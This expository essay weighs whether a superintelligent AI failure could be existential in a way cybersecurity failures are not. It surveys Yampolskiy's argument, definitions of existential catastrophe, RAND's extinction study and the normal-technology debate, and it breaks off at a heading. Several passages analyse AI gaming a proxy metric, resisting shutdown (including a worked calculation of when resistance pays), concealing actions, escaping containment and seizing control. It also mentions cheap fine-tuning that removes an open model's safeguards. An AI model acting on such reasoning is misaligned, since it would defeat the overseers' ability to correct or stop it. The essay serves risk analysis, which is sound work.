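# Could a Superintelligent System's Failure Be an Existential Catastrophe? A Comparison with Cybersecurity Failures

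## The claim that one AI failure could be final

Cybersecurity is the protection of computers, networks and data from attackers. AI safety, a younger field, is the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm as they grow more capable. The two fields share methods and some researchers, but the consequences of failure may differ. When security fails, the victims usually lose money or privacy, then repair the damage and fix the vulnerability. Some researchers argue that one failure of a sufficiently powerful AI system could cause human extinction or permanently cripple humanity, leaving nobody able to repair the damage.

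In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that the damage from a failed security system is "unpleasant but tolerable in most cases", while a single failure of a superintelligent system "may cause an existential risk event". Superintelligence here means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. The version published in the journal *Foresight*, *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples* (Yampolskiy, 2018), repeats the claim in its abstract in almost the same words. It doesn't list the 2016 co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, which appears to be a joke about a word processor.

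### The five premises

Most of the reasoning sits in one dense paragraph of the 2016 paper. Taken apart, it contains five premises.

1. The worst AI failure is vastly more severe than a security failure. A security failure costs someone money, privacy or occasionally a life. If the safety mechanism around a superintelligent system fails, "everyone may lose everything", and Yampolskiy extends the possible loss to all biological life in the universe.
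2. Security offers further chances, and superintelligence offers one. Defenders who lose a round can do better in the next. With superintelligence, "learning from failure is not an option".
3. Security fails by degrees, and control of a superintelligence fails completely. An intruder may get away with only a little data. A superintelligence is either safe and controlled or it is not.
4. Every security system eventually fails, so nobody can reach the goal of zero failures. Cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, whereas AI safety has to ensure that no attack ever gets past the safety mechanisms.
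5. Only one real test is possible. People cannot rehearse with a superintelligence, because the first full trial is already the real thing.

Yampolskiy's "Fundamental Theorem of Security" is the claim that every security system eventually fails. It has no mathematical proof and is a generalisation from a long history of defeated protections, such as picked locks, escapes from maximum-security prisons, forged signatures and broken cryptographic protocols. His companion rule for AI is that a system designed to do X will eventually fail to do X.

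Part of the argument is that a superintelligent system would be hard to test safely. Software companies find many of their bugs by releasing almost-finished programs to volunteers, but this is a poor method if one bug could kill everyone. While AI remains near human level, a person can play the part of the AI and try to defeat the safeguards. No person can do this for an AI above that level, and the testers would not know what to look for. Yampolskiy asks whether the effects of switching on such a system would be immediate or slow, local or distant, and whether anyone would notice them.

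Each premise supports a different part of the claim. A failure could be severe and still leave people a second chance, so severity alone does not make it final. The all-or-nothing premise rules out smaller failures that might have served as warnings, and the testing premise rules out trial runs. The premise of eventual failure makes the catastrophe something to expect rather than only a possibility.

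The severity claim is that a failure "may" be existential, so even if every safeguard eventually fails, it follows only that an existential catastrophe may happen. To conclude that one will happen, or probably will, one also needs the chance that a given failure is existential, and the paper gives no figure for that. Its conclusion also allows that general AI might prove impossible to build, or that the first one might happen to be neutral towards humans.

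The claim also applies only to very capable systems. Yampolskiy considers failures of narrow AI, meaning systems that cannot move to a new domain without substantial redesign, about as serious as ordinary cybersecurity failures. His timeline lists sixteen narrow AI failures from 1959 to 2016, of varying severity, including a false alarm of nuclear attack in 1983, the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, a factory robot that killed a man in 2015 and a Go program that lost a single game. He expects such failures to become more frequent and more serious as capability grows.

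It is less clear at what level of capability the severity changes in kind. The paper refers to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can switch between domains as a person can, in one sentence and to superintelligence, which is a different level, in the next. Today's general-purpose models can write code and summarise contracts without being redesigned, so they are not narrow in Yampolskiy's sense, but they fall short of superintelligence as defined above. The 2016 paper describes separating narrow projects from potentially general ones as an open problem.

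Yampolskiy has since kept to the core of this argument. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used a group of language models to extract chains of premises from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, and checked a sample of thirty speakers with human coders. Their reconstruction of Yampolskiy's interview includes the premise that existential risks allow no second chance, "unlike cybersecurity where mistakes can be recovered from". It also compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because somebody would have to write the most complex software ever made with zero bugs and keep it that way for a century or more.

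Koçak and colleagues then compare this chain with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who considers such risks overstated. Both men treat extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep pace, whether a population of well-behaved AI systems could make a failure recoverable, and whether the historical pattern of countermeasures following every new threat applies to a threat nobody can recover from. The last two disagreements concern recovery, which suggests that the recovery premise deserves at least as much attention as the severity premise.

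Yampolskiy's later paper *On Controllability of AI* (2020) moves somewhat away from the goal of zero failures. It still holds that people can never fully control advanced AI, but it calls for minimising the risk, a goal that can be partly met.

### What makes a catastrophe existential

*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* traces the term "existential risk" to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who meant an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". An existential catastrophe is such an outcome, and an existential risk is the chance of one. Yampolskiy's phrase "existential risk event" doesn't separate the two, but he clearly means the catastrophe in context.

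Extinction is only one way to get there. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate three endpoints:

- Extinction: no living member of *Homo sapiens* remains.
- Irreversible collapse: people survive, but they have permanently lost the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation.
- Permanent disempowerment: people survive, perhaps in comfort, but they have permanently lost meaningful influence over their collective future and any realistic way to regain it.

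Extinction and permanent collapse need separate arguments. Human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to very different degrees, so a process that wrecks the world's institutions would need some further mechanism to kill every survivor. Evidence that a collapse would last a long time does not establish that it would be permanent, because a society that has not recovered after fifty years may still recover later.

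Their framework separates severity from recovery using two probabilities. p is the chance that AI causes a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q is the chance that humanity then avoids all three endpoints. The chance of an existential outcome by this route is p × (1 − Q). To use invented numbers, if p is 10 per cent and Q is 90 per cent, that chance is 1 per cent. Yampolskiy's second premise amounts to claiming that Q is close to zero for superintelligence. The total risk also includes a second term for existential outcomes that arrive without such a catastrophe, as gradual disempowerment might.

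Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion "not completely clear" and asks, among other things, whether to define it ex post, by how things turn out, or ex ante, by the prospects that remain at the time. If a disaster left humanity a one-in-a-hundred chance of recovery and humanity did recover, the disaster would not count as an existential catastrophe ex post, but arguably would ex ante. Sienicki and Sienicki take the ex post view, holding that a low estimated chance of recovery does not by itself make a collapse irreversible.

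Whether a failure is existential also depends on who counts as humanity. Yampolskiy counts only unaltered humans, so a future in which uploaded or heavily enhanced people replace the rest of us would be a loss by his definition. Sienicki and Sienicki note that some analysts count human descendants or other successors as a continuation of humanity. On that view, the disappearance of the biological species need not be an existential catastrophe. Most of the comparison with cybersecurity needs only the ordinary meaning, which is people much as they are now and their descendants.

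### Four kinds of failure

"Failure" covers at least four different events, and a remedy for one may not help with another. Most of the distinctions below come from *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sorts risks by who or what intends harm.

A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. Under DeepMind's definition, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, where "knowingly" is broad enough to include a bias acquired in training. DeepMind gives the example of a model that confidently gives answers it knows are wrong, because they will pass human checks.

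An honest error involves no such conflict. For example, an AI agent (a system that takes sequences of actions toward a goal) running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance, causing a blackout. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) call this a pure malfunction and warn that such events might happen occasionally even if researchers solved alignment.

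In misuse, a person intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, as when a hacker plans an attack on critical infrastructure with a model's help. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for reducing misalignment plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want will also do what people with terrible aims want. They think techniques that don't raise this risk are possible in principle.

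The last of the four kinds of failure is a breach of the security around the system. Either an outsider steals the model's weights, the numerical parameters set in training, or the system itself escapes the environment meant to contain it. This kind is the closest to what a security engineer would call a failure.

Real cases mix these. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help copy its weights out of the company. They also describe structural risks, which are harms that arise when many people, organisations and AI systems interact and no single one is at fault. It is hard to call these harms a failure of any particular system, but they matter for gradual disempowerment.

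The 2016 paper by Yampolskiy and Spellchecker uses "failure" in two senses. Its timeline lists errors and badly learned goals that come from the system's own intelligence, and deliberately leaves out hacking. Its argument that one failure could be final compares AI safety with cybersecurity. In that argument, a failure is a breach of the safety mechanism around a dangerous system, and the goal is to let no attack through. The paper connects the two senses by describing AI that people deliberately make malevolent as the most dangerous type, and by holding that a safety mechanism is not functional if it can't resist hostile humans.

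### A scale of severity

How severe an event must be to count as a "catastrophe" also varies by field. The insurance industry uses the word for widespread events that significantly affect the market. The United States alone has about 70 property catastrophes a year, most of them minor (*What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost*, 2026). In *Rewriting History*, Johansmeyer (2026) applies the term to computer attacks that have a significant number of victims and cause economic losses above $800 million in 2025 dollars. Losses from an attack on a single victim do not count, however large. Johansmeyer chose $800 million instead of $1 billion partly because the lower threshold adds two events to a short list.

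California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, sets a legal threshold of similar size for advanced AI. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. A California State Assembly analysis of the bill gives the same figures. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft, or evading the control of its developer or user. Among the incidents that developers must report, the statute lists theft of model weights separately from loss of control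 over a model.

| Level | Threshold | Can humanity recover? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber catastrophe (Johansmeyer) | More than $800 million in losses, many victims | Not part of the definition |
| Catastrophic risk under SB 53 (AGORA) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in one incident | Not part of the definition |
| Global catastrophe | Severe worldwide harm; no agreed figure | Yes, by definition |
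| Existential catastrophe (Sienicki and Sienicki) | Extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment | No, by definition |

The top two rows are close to each other and far from all the others. Fifty deaths are roughly one in every 160 million people alive. The insurance market Lloyd's of London estimates that a hypothetical attack on the world's financial system would cost $3.5 trillion over five years, though Johansmeyer is skeptical of such estimates. Even that sum, more than four thousand times the threshold for a cyber catastrophe, measures economic damage rather than permanent loss.

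Stix and colleagues tried to put the whole range of losses on one scale. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but could attach a dollar figure to only 12. Those figures run from $30 billion to $550 trillion, and four of the scenarios end in extinction. The scale is logarithmic, running from 0 for a $1 loss to 100 for a $550 trillion loss, so each added point multiplies the loss by the same amount. By their formula, an $800 million cyber catastrophe scores about 60, although a loss that scores 100 is almost 700,000 times as large. Their threshold for existential catastrophe is illustrative because they found no numerical definition of the term in the literature.

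The scale has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both. That estimate cannot distinguish between an enormous loss that people recover from and an equal loss that they do not recover from, which is the difference that matters most here. Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of scope because of its uncertain nature.

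### Two test cases

Suppose an AI system causes a disaster that kills a billion people, about one in eight, and the survivors keep enough knowledge, organisation and freedom of action to rebuild. This would be far worse than any cyber catastrophe. It would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because none of the three endpoints would have occurred. The failure would also be survivable, meaning that people could repair the damage and change their methods. The case satisfies Yampolskiy's premise about severity but contradicts the premise that superintelligence allows only one chance.

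Whether the disaster counts as existential depends on what happens to the survivors. If it left an AI system permanently in charge of them, it would be existential even though they rebuilt their cities. Anyone who judges a disaster by the prospects at the time would also have to consider how secure the recovery looked on the first day.

Suppose that nobody dies. People are healthy and rich, and AI systems run the economy, the courts and the armed forces well, but over some decades people have lost every realistic means of changing those systems' goals. This outcome meets none of the monetary or casualty thresholds above. It is still an existential catastrophe under the definition of permanent disempowerment, provided that the loss is real and permanent. A society that hands most decisions to machines but can still replace them, or revise their instructions, has kept its influence. Sienicki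 and Sienicki accept that the verdict involves a value judgement about which forms of influence matter, and whose. A reader who cares only about welfare may see little wrong with this outcome.

The prosperous case also fits badly with the phrase "a single failure". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* raises the question of whether an existential catastrophe has to be a specific event, or even look catastrophic. Yampolskiy's argument applies directly if a misaligned system seizes control on a particular day and then treats people well, because the seizure is a single failure. But people could also give up control gradually, through thousands of decisions that each look reasonable. No one decision would then be the failure, and people might have many chances to turn back along the way.

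## How a failure could reach existential scale

Yampolskiy goes from a failed safety mechanism to the loss of everything in one step. Most machine failures, such as aircraft crashes and network outages, don't endanger humanity, so anyone who thinks an AI failure could be existential has to explain the steps between the failure and the catastrophe, whether they take a day or several decades.

### Five links

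Sienicki and Sienicki describe the route to existential catastrophe as a series of transitions, each of which a barrier could prevent. They don't estimate how likely the whole route is. The route through a worldwide disaster can be condensed into five steps.

| Link | What has to happen | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | A capable system pursues a harmful goal, makes a grave error or follows a harmful instruction | Alignment, testing before release, limits on what users can request |
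| Access | The system has, or gains, some way to affect the world | Isolation, narrow permissions, checks before irreversible actions |
| Spread | Damage passes from one organisation or network to many others | Backups, alternative suppliers, independent operators |
| Failed intervention | People notice too late or cannot stop the process | Monitoring, tested shutdown procedures, clear authority to use them |
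| Failed recovery | Humanity dies out, or survivors permanently lose the means to rebuild or to govern themselves | Surviving people, knowledge, institutions and freedom of action |

Each link needs its own evidence. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is evidence of capability, but it doesn't show whether the system can reach the controls of a power station. If a model resists shutdown in a laboratory test, researchers learn something about its behaviour but very little about whether it could defeat the staff of a real data centre. An attack that closed hospitals across a continent would be evidence that damage can spread, but not that the survivors could never reopen them.

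The links need not come in this order, and some routes skip one. Misuse, for example, can begin with an obedient system. A brief action can have lasting effects even if the system never plans against anyone. Strengthening one barrier closes only the routes that run through it.

A chain with many links can still be probable if each link is likely once the earlier ones have occurred. To use invented numbers, five links at 50 per cent each give the whole chain a chance of about 3 per cent, but at 90 per cent each the chance is 59 per cent. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against assuming that the barriers fail independently, since monitoring, shutdown and recovery may all rely on the same communications or institutions. A system actively working against its overseers would make joint failure more likely, because it could attack several barriers at once.

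The 2026 International AI Safety Report, cited in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), judged that the AI systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better at planning on its own over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently behaved in ways that resemble the feared rogue systems. The listed abilities all belong to the first four links of the chain, so even if a system had all of them, someone would still have to explain why people never regained control.

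### Why many goals favour power and survival

The first link can arise without any hostility towards people. Designers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they train or instruct a system using a substitute. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce the number of open complaints. The agent can satisfy that instruction just as well by closing complaints unread as by solving them, and closing them is quicker. Its goal doesn't include the customers' satisfaction. The consequences are small because the agent controls only a list of complaints.

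Some things have instrumental value for almost any goal, which means they help to achieve it. Money, computing power, information and human cooperation are useful both for curing a disease and for cornering a market. So is continuing to run, because a system can't work towards either goal once it has stopped. In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued on these grounds that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals and acquire resources.

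Part of the reasoning is mathematical. If one set of plans contains every plan in another set and some more, the best plan in the larger set is at least as good as the best plan in the smaller one, provided that having the extra options has no downside.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain mathematical models of decision-making, optimal behaviour tends to keep options open. For example, a system might have to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a single room, where it must stay, and the right door leads to a corridor with three rooms. If each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the one its goal favours, the right door is the better choice for three goals out of four. Shutdown resembles the left door because it leaves only one outcome.

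Whether a system has reason to resist shutdown also depends on its chance of success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system cares only about finishing a task. If it accepts shutdown, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone else finishes the task. If it resists and succeeds, the chance rises to 90 per cent. If it resists and fails, its operators cancel the task and the chance falls to zero. Resisting is the better choice only if it has more than about a 22 per cent chance of success. A system that does better by accepting shutdown could therefore do better by resisting once it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same.

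Sienicki and Sienicki are careful about how much this proves. Turner's theorems cover optimal behaviour under particular assumptions about the environment and the range of possible goals. A trained system may not behave optimally, and training it with a reward does not guarantee that it will try to maximise that reward afterwards. Its goal might also give proper weight to authorised shutdown. Acquiring resources to gain more options takes time and can provoke a response. Joseph Carlsmith's 2022 version of the argument therefore needs further premises about what systems can do, where people deploy them and how much power they could gain. The instrumental argument gives a reason to look for power-seeking in many kinds of capable system, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model seeks power.

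### Access, spread and the off switch

However intelligent a system is, it cannot harm the outside world without some connection to it, but it may not have to escape to get one. Operators often give systems broad permissions to make them more useful, and a model that only produces text can still influence events if people act on its advice. Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) gives an extreme example of delegation from well before modern AI, the Soviet Union's Dead Hand system, which was designed to launch a nuclear counterstrike automatically if the country's leaders had been killed.

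Damage spreads because essential services depend on each other. Communications need electricity, and crews repairing the power grid need communications, so an outage in either can prolong an outage in the other. In 2010, Sergey Buldyrev and colleagues used mathematical models to show that two interdependent networks can be more fragile together than either is alone. Once a cascade of failures has begun, it can continue without an AI directing it. Widely used AI models add another dependency, since a flaw in one model can simultaneously affect every organisation that relies on it. But real infrastructure has backups and emergency procedures, and the mathematical models don't establish that a cascade would be permanent, let alone fatal to everyone.

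People could often switch off a model running on known machines. But the usual argument that they could switch off a dangerous system assumes, according to Sienicki and Sienicki, that they detect the danger in time, can find the components responsible, and can stop those components without causing a greater hazard. Each assumption is less likely to hold as a system becomes more widespread and more useful. If hospitals and payment systems depend on it, its operators may hesitate to stop it even if they have the legal right and the physical means. Stopping the original system also doesn't undo the effects of instructions that other machines or people have already carried out. Nielsen compares the problem to turning off Facebook, which would be technically possible but would meet resistance from everyone whose interests now depend on it.

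In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) define loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. Under this definition, people could lose control of an AI and regain it days later. They propose emergency protocols for such incidents, and these protocols would be pointless if every loss of control were permanent.

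### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American. He and two colleagues tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

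The team examined nuclear war, pathogens and the deliberate heating of the planet.

For nuclear war, they considered three ways AI might cause the weapons to be used: a government could include AI in its decisions, an AI could deceive the decision-makers, or an AI could gain unauthorised control of the weapons. None led to extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout could not cover all usable farmland. Some people would survive and might rebuild.

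Disease was harder to dismiss as an extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To cause extinction, an AI would therefore also have to find and kill the communities that had isolated themselves. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's conclusion that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, "but we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article goes slightly further and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat.

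The team thought ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move as far as the poles. However, some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave nowhere habitable. The amount needed is less than the mass of plastic that people make in a year. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". No other route came as close to refuting the hypothesis, but this was also the route in which the team had the least idea what AI would add.

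In all three cases, RAND found that an AI would need four things:

- an objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers

Vermeer writes that the attempt would fail if any of the four requirements were unmet, although somebody might build a system that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. The last requirement is currently a serious obstacle. If a pandemic killed the people who run power stations and data centres, the AI would probably stop working before it reached the survivors.

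RAND's requirement that a system have the objective of causing extinction is compatible with the claim that hostility is unnecessary, because extinction could be a step towards some other goal. A system might set out to remove every possible source of interference without hating people. But the RAND finding counts against purely accidental extinction. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, and an ordinary malfunction would be very unlikely to make a system find and kill isolated survivors.

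The study is limited because it covers only three routes, a small sample of what a system far more intelligent than its investigators might attempt, and the team considered them mostly one at a time. The report acknowledges that an attacker might combine methods. It also notes that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so humanity could survive the initial catastrophe and still die out later. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that some past cataclysms might have wiped out humans if they had happened now.

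### Control is easier than extinction

Humanity's dispersal protects it much less against permanent disempowerment than against extinction. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on such risks, makes this point by noting that people who seize power seldom kill all their subjects. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in every 8,000 people in the country.

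By this argument, an AI could take control after doing far less damage than extinction requires. If it then wanted to kill everyone, it could take as long as it liked. A reader objects in a comment under the article that this changes the subject, because RAND deliberately studied only extinction. The objection is a fair defense of RAND, but it doesn't justify citing the study as evidence that AI poses no existential risk.

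The Dutch example is less useful for showing that a loss of control would be permanent. Rotterdam is evidence that an attacker can take control of a population with little effort, but Allied armies ended the occupation after five years, which suggests that such control may not last. If an AI had a decisive strategic advantage worldwide, there would be no foreign army to come to the rescue, but the claim that people could never regain control from within needs a separate argument. An AI that still depended on human workers might have a strong reason to keep them alive, so RAND's fourth requirement is a much greater obstacle to extinction than to disempowerment.

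### Limits of matter and time

However intelligent a system is, it has to obtain equipment, wait for deliveries and get people or other machines to do things. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, imagines a machine that becomes superintelligent within minutes and immediately devises a perfect plan against humanity. If the plan needs billions of doses of something, or transmitters all over the world, the machine has to wait for factories to make them, which gives people a chance to stop it.

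Sienicki and Sienicki similarly distinguish intelligence from resources, authority and the ability to coordinate others. A system of modest intelligence with authority over something critical may be more dangerous than a highly intelligent one that isn't connected to anything.

These limits give people time to respond, but that time is useful only if they know they need to. A system that hid its preparations could spend months inside Sotos's window without anyone responding, which is why concealment is one of RAND's four requirements. A system without a body might also use people or robots to act physically. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that an AI could steal money and hire people for whatever tasks it needed. A separate RAND paper warns that millions of robots may one day be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also predicts that robots will do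 more good than harm in most settings, and says that existing security practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly.

Nielsen's definition of superintelligence includes physical action as well as superhuman performance at virtually any cognitive task. He accepts that physics and economics would still constrain such a system. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how long the physical steps would take and whether anyone would notice them. Neither side has much direct evidence, since such systems do not yet exist.

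### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor raise a broader objection, comparing AI to electricity and the internet. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into products, and diffusion, in which people and organisations adopt the products and change how they work. A large language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is a product. A firm reorganising its whole business around such editors comes much later. Narayanan stresses that a model's test results don't show whether anyone will find a product built on it useful. According to a course page at Aalborg University, he and Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive over decades and think existing institutions can keep people in control.

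Narayanan and Kapoor describe a causal chain from capability to power and from power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will acquire power, so they concentrate on giving it the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capability from turning into power, using methods that don't require a guarantee that the system's goals are good. These include monitoring, fail-safes and the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

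The later essay *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* responds to readers who moved towards the normal-technology thesis after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. It says these readers may not have understood the thesis, which is about how technology enters society and was never based on models being weak. By the same reasoning, a run of impressive models would not refute it.

Critics dispute the claim about speed. The AI Futures Project, in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects AI to begin improving itself recursively within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting systems would make calculations about what AI cannot do irrelevant. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on the debate, argues that profit and the rivalry between the United States and China would overcome the barriers to diffusion. It cites a scenario in which both countries set up special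 economic zones for that purpose. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

Slow diffusion would protect people against some failures better than others. It limits how much hospitals, banks and power grids depend on AI, and so limits the damage if the AI fails. It also gives regulators time to notice smaller problems. But a developer can connect an experimental model to the internet before it has any customers, and the model could do harm there without being widely adopted. For that kind of failure, the second part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, about restricting access, matters most, and its success depends on whether developers impose the restrictions.

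### Danger in the systems people already have

Sotos distinguishes a central system, which makes decisions, from the peripheral systems through which it affects the world, such as weapons, laboratories and communications. He places the danger entirely in the peripheral systems. An asteroid has no intelligence but can destroy a civilisation. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he could have a million people killed in two years because he controlled the Soviet security apparatus. Sotos remarks that the same brain could not have done this in Switzerland.

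He concludes from this that people with specialised software will be able to misuse any dangerous peripheral system before a superintelligence can. Biotechnology worries him most. The sensible response is to make the peripheral systems harder to misuse, which would help against both malicious people and malicious machines.

Sotos supports the argument with a simple model. Suppose N people can each end civilisation, and each has a small chance P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does is approximately ln 2 ÷ (N × P). With 3,000 such people, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same chance shortens it by 28 days. With 30,000 people, the median is 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

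The result depends heavily on giving the superintelligence the same P as a person. Sotos also considers a far more murderous machine, with a P of 5 per cent per year, which he equates to 50,000 extra people. By his formula, adding 50,000 people to the original 3,000 cuts the median from 231 years to about 13, a substantial reduction. Sotos answers that a world with 50,000 people capable of ending civilisation is both more likely and nearer in time than a machine that wants to kill everyone. If he is right, most of the risk comes from people, but the machine would account for most of it if access to dangerous biology stays restricted to a few.

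Sotos's model also stops at the collapse of civilisation, which he counts as an existential threat even if humanity might recover. A person who starts a pandemic has little influence over the survivors afterwards and may well be among the dead. A system that survived the disaster could obstruct their recovery, if it had a reason to and could run without them. So even if people and machines were equally able to cause a collapse, a machine might be much more able to make it permanent.

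### Danger without a rogue system

Nielsen agrees with Sotos that attention to rogue AI has distracted people, but unlike Sotos, he thinks superintelligence matters a great deal. He sees the danger in the technologies it would make available. He asks whether there is a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. Nick Bostrom calls the idea that such a recipe might exist the "vulnerable world hypothesis". Nobody knows of one today, but a system that greatly accelerated science might find one that people would otherwise have taken centuries to discover, or would never have found.

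Alignment would not remove this danger, because deep knowledge can be used for good and bad purposes. Quantum mechanics led to both modern semiconductors and nuclear weapons. A company might build a system that refuses dangerous requests, but armies and others with different aims could build one that doesn't. Removing safeguards can also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an open model far more helpful with dangerous biology.

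The objective of mass killing could come from people instead of the machine. Nielsen's example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited more than 10,000 people, some of them with scientific training. Some members tried to bring about the end of the world with chemical and biological weapons, killing dozens of people and harming thousands. Advanced AI might give a similar group the competence that Aum lacked. People would then supply the first of RAND's four requirements, and AI would help with some of the others.

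Nielsen argues that much alignment work increases the danger. Training models on human feedback made ChatGPT polite enough to become a mass product, and its success attracted money and talent to the race for more powerful systems. In a postscript, he says he does not want unaligned AI. Control over a system may be necessary for safety, he writes, but people who control one system can still be endangered by what others do with a similar one.

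Nielsen thinks the best reply is that institutions will adapt. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer, and they could screen orders for biological materials, control equipment and use AI for defence. He accepts that this works in the short term but doubts that it will keep up with a sudden jump in capability. One of his examples gives the optimists some support. Scientists working towards mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, publicly abandoned the work before anyone had made one, after concluding that such organisms might evade immune defences and cause mass extinctions. It helped that few other people had the skill to continue the work, but Nielsen expects powerful AI to erode that advantage.

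Nielsen's argument is strongest on severity. He says he uses "xrisk" to mean both extinction and disasters that might kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. A technology that killed 90 per cent of humanity would leave about 800 million people, a thousand times as many as survive RAND's hypothetical pathogen. Nielsen finds little comfort in that, because war and failed infrastructure would kill many of the survivors. This is a reason to expect a far worse catastrophe, but he does not show that those who remained could never recover.

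## Is there only one chance to get it right?

People who survive a catastrophe may be able to rebuild and change their methods. Yampolskiy holds that superintelligence would allow neither a second attempt nor a rehearsal. Researchers have argued about this for years, often at cross purposes, because "only one chance" can stand for three different claims:

- Nobody can learn from an existential failure after it happens.
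- Nobody can learn anything about the problem before it happens.
- People will not learn enough beforehand to prevent it.

By definition, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe and try again. Extinction would leave nobody to learn, and permanently disempowered people might understand what went wrong but be unable to fix it. This is true of every existential risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI safety research, defended the idea that there is a single chance to get artificial superintelligence (ASI) right in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). A commenter asked whether any extinction problem allows more than one chance. If "a single chance" only means that extinction is irreversible, it adds nothing to calling AI an extinction risk.

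In reply, another reader more usefully defined a critical try as one that is likely to prevent further tries. An incoming asteroid mostly sets a deadline. With enough warning, people could send a mission to deflect it and, if it failed, send another. But a hostile superintelligence, once launched, could stop anyone from launching a better one.

Hardly anyone defends the claim that people can learn nothing beforehand, although critics have attributed it to Yudkowsky. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI on human feedback, accused him of often switching between this claim and the more modest one that alignment has to work on the first critical try. Yudkowsky rejects in his essay the related idea that people must get everything right from theory alone: "I have never said anything like this". A reader who checked the 2022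 list of dangers that Christiano was answering found that Yudkowsky did allow for gathering information from weaker systems, but was so negative about its value that Christiano's summary was only a mild exaggeration.

Both sides expect people to learn something from weaker systems, but they still disagree about whether it will be enough.

### The first critical try

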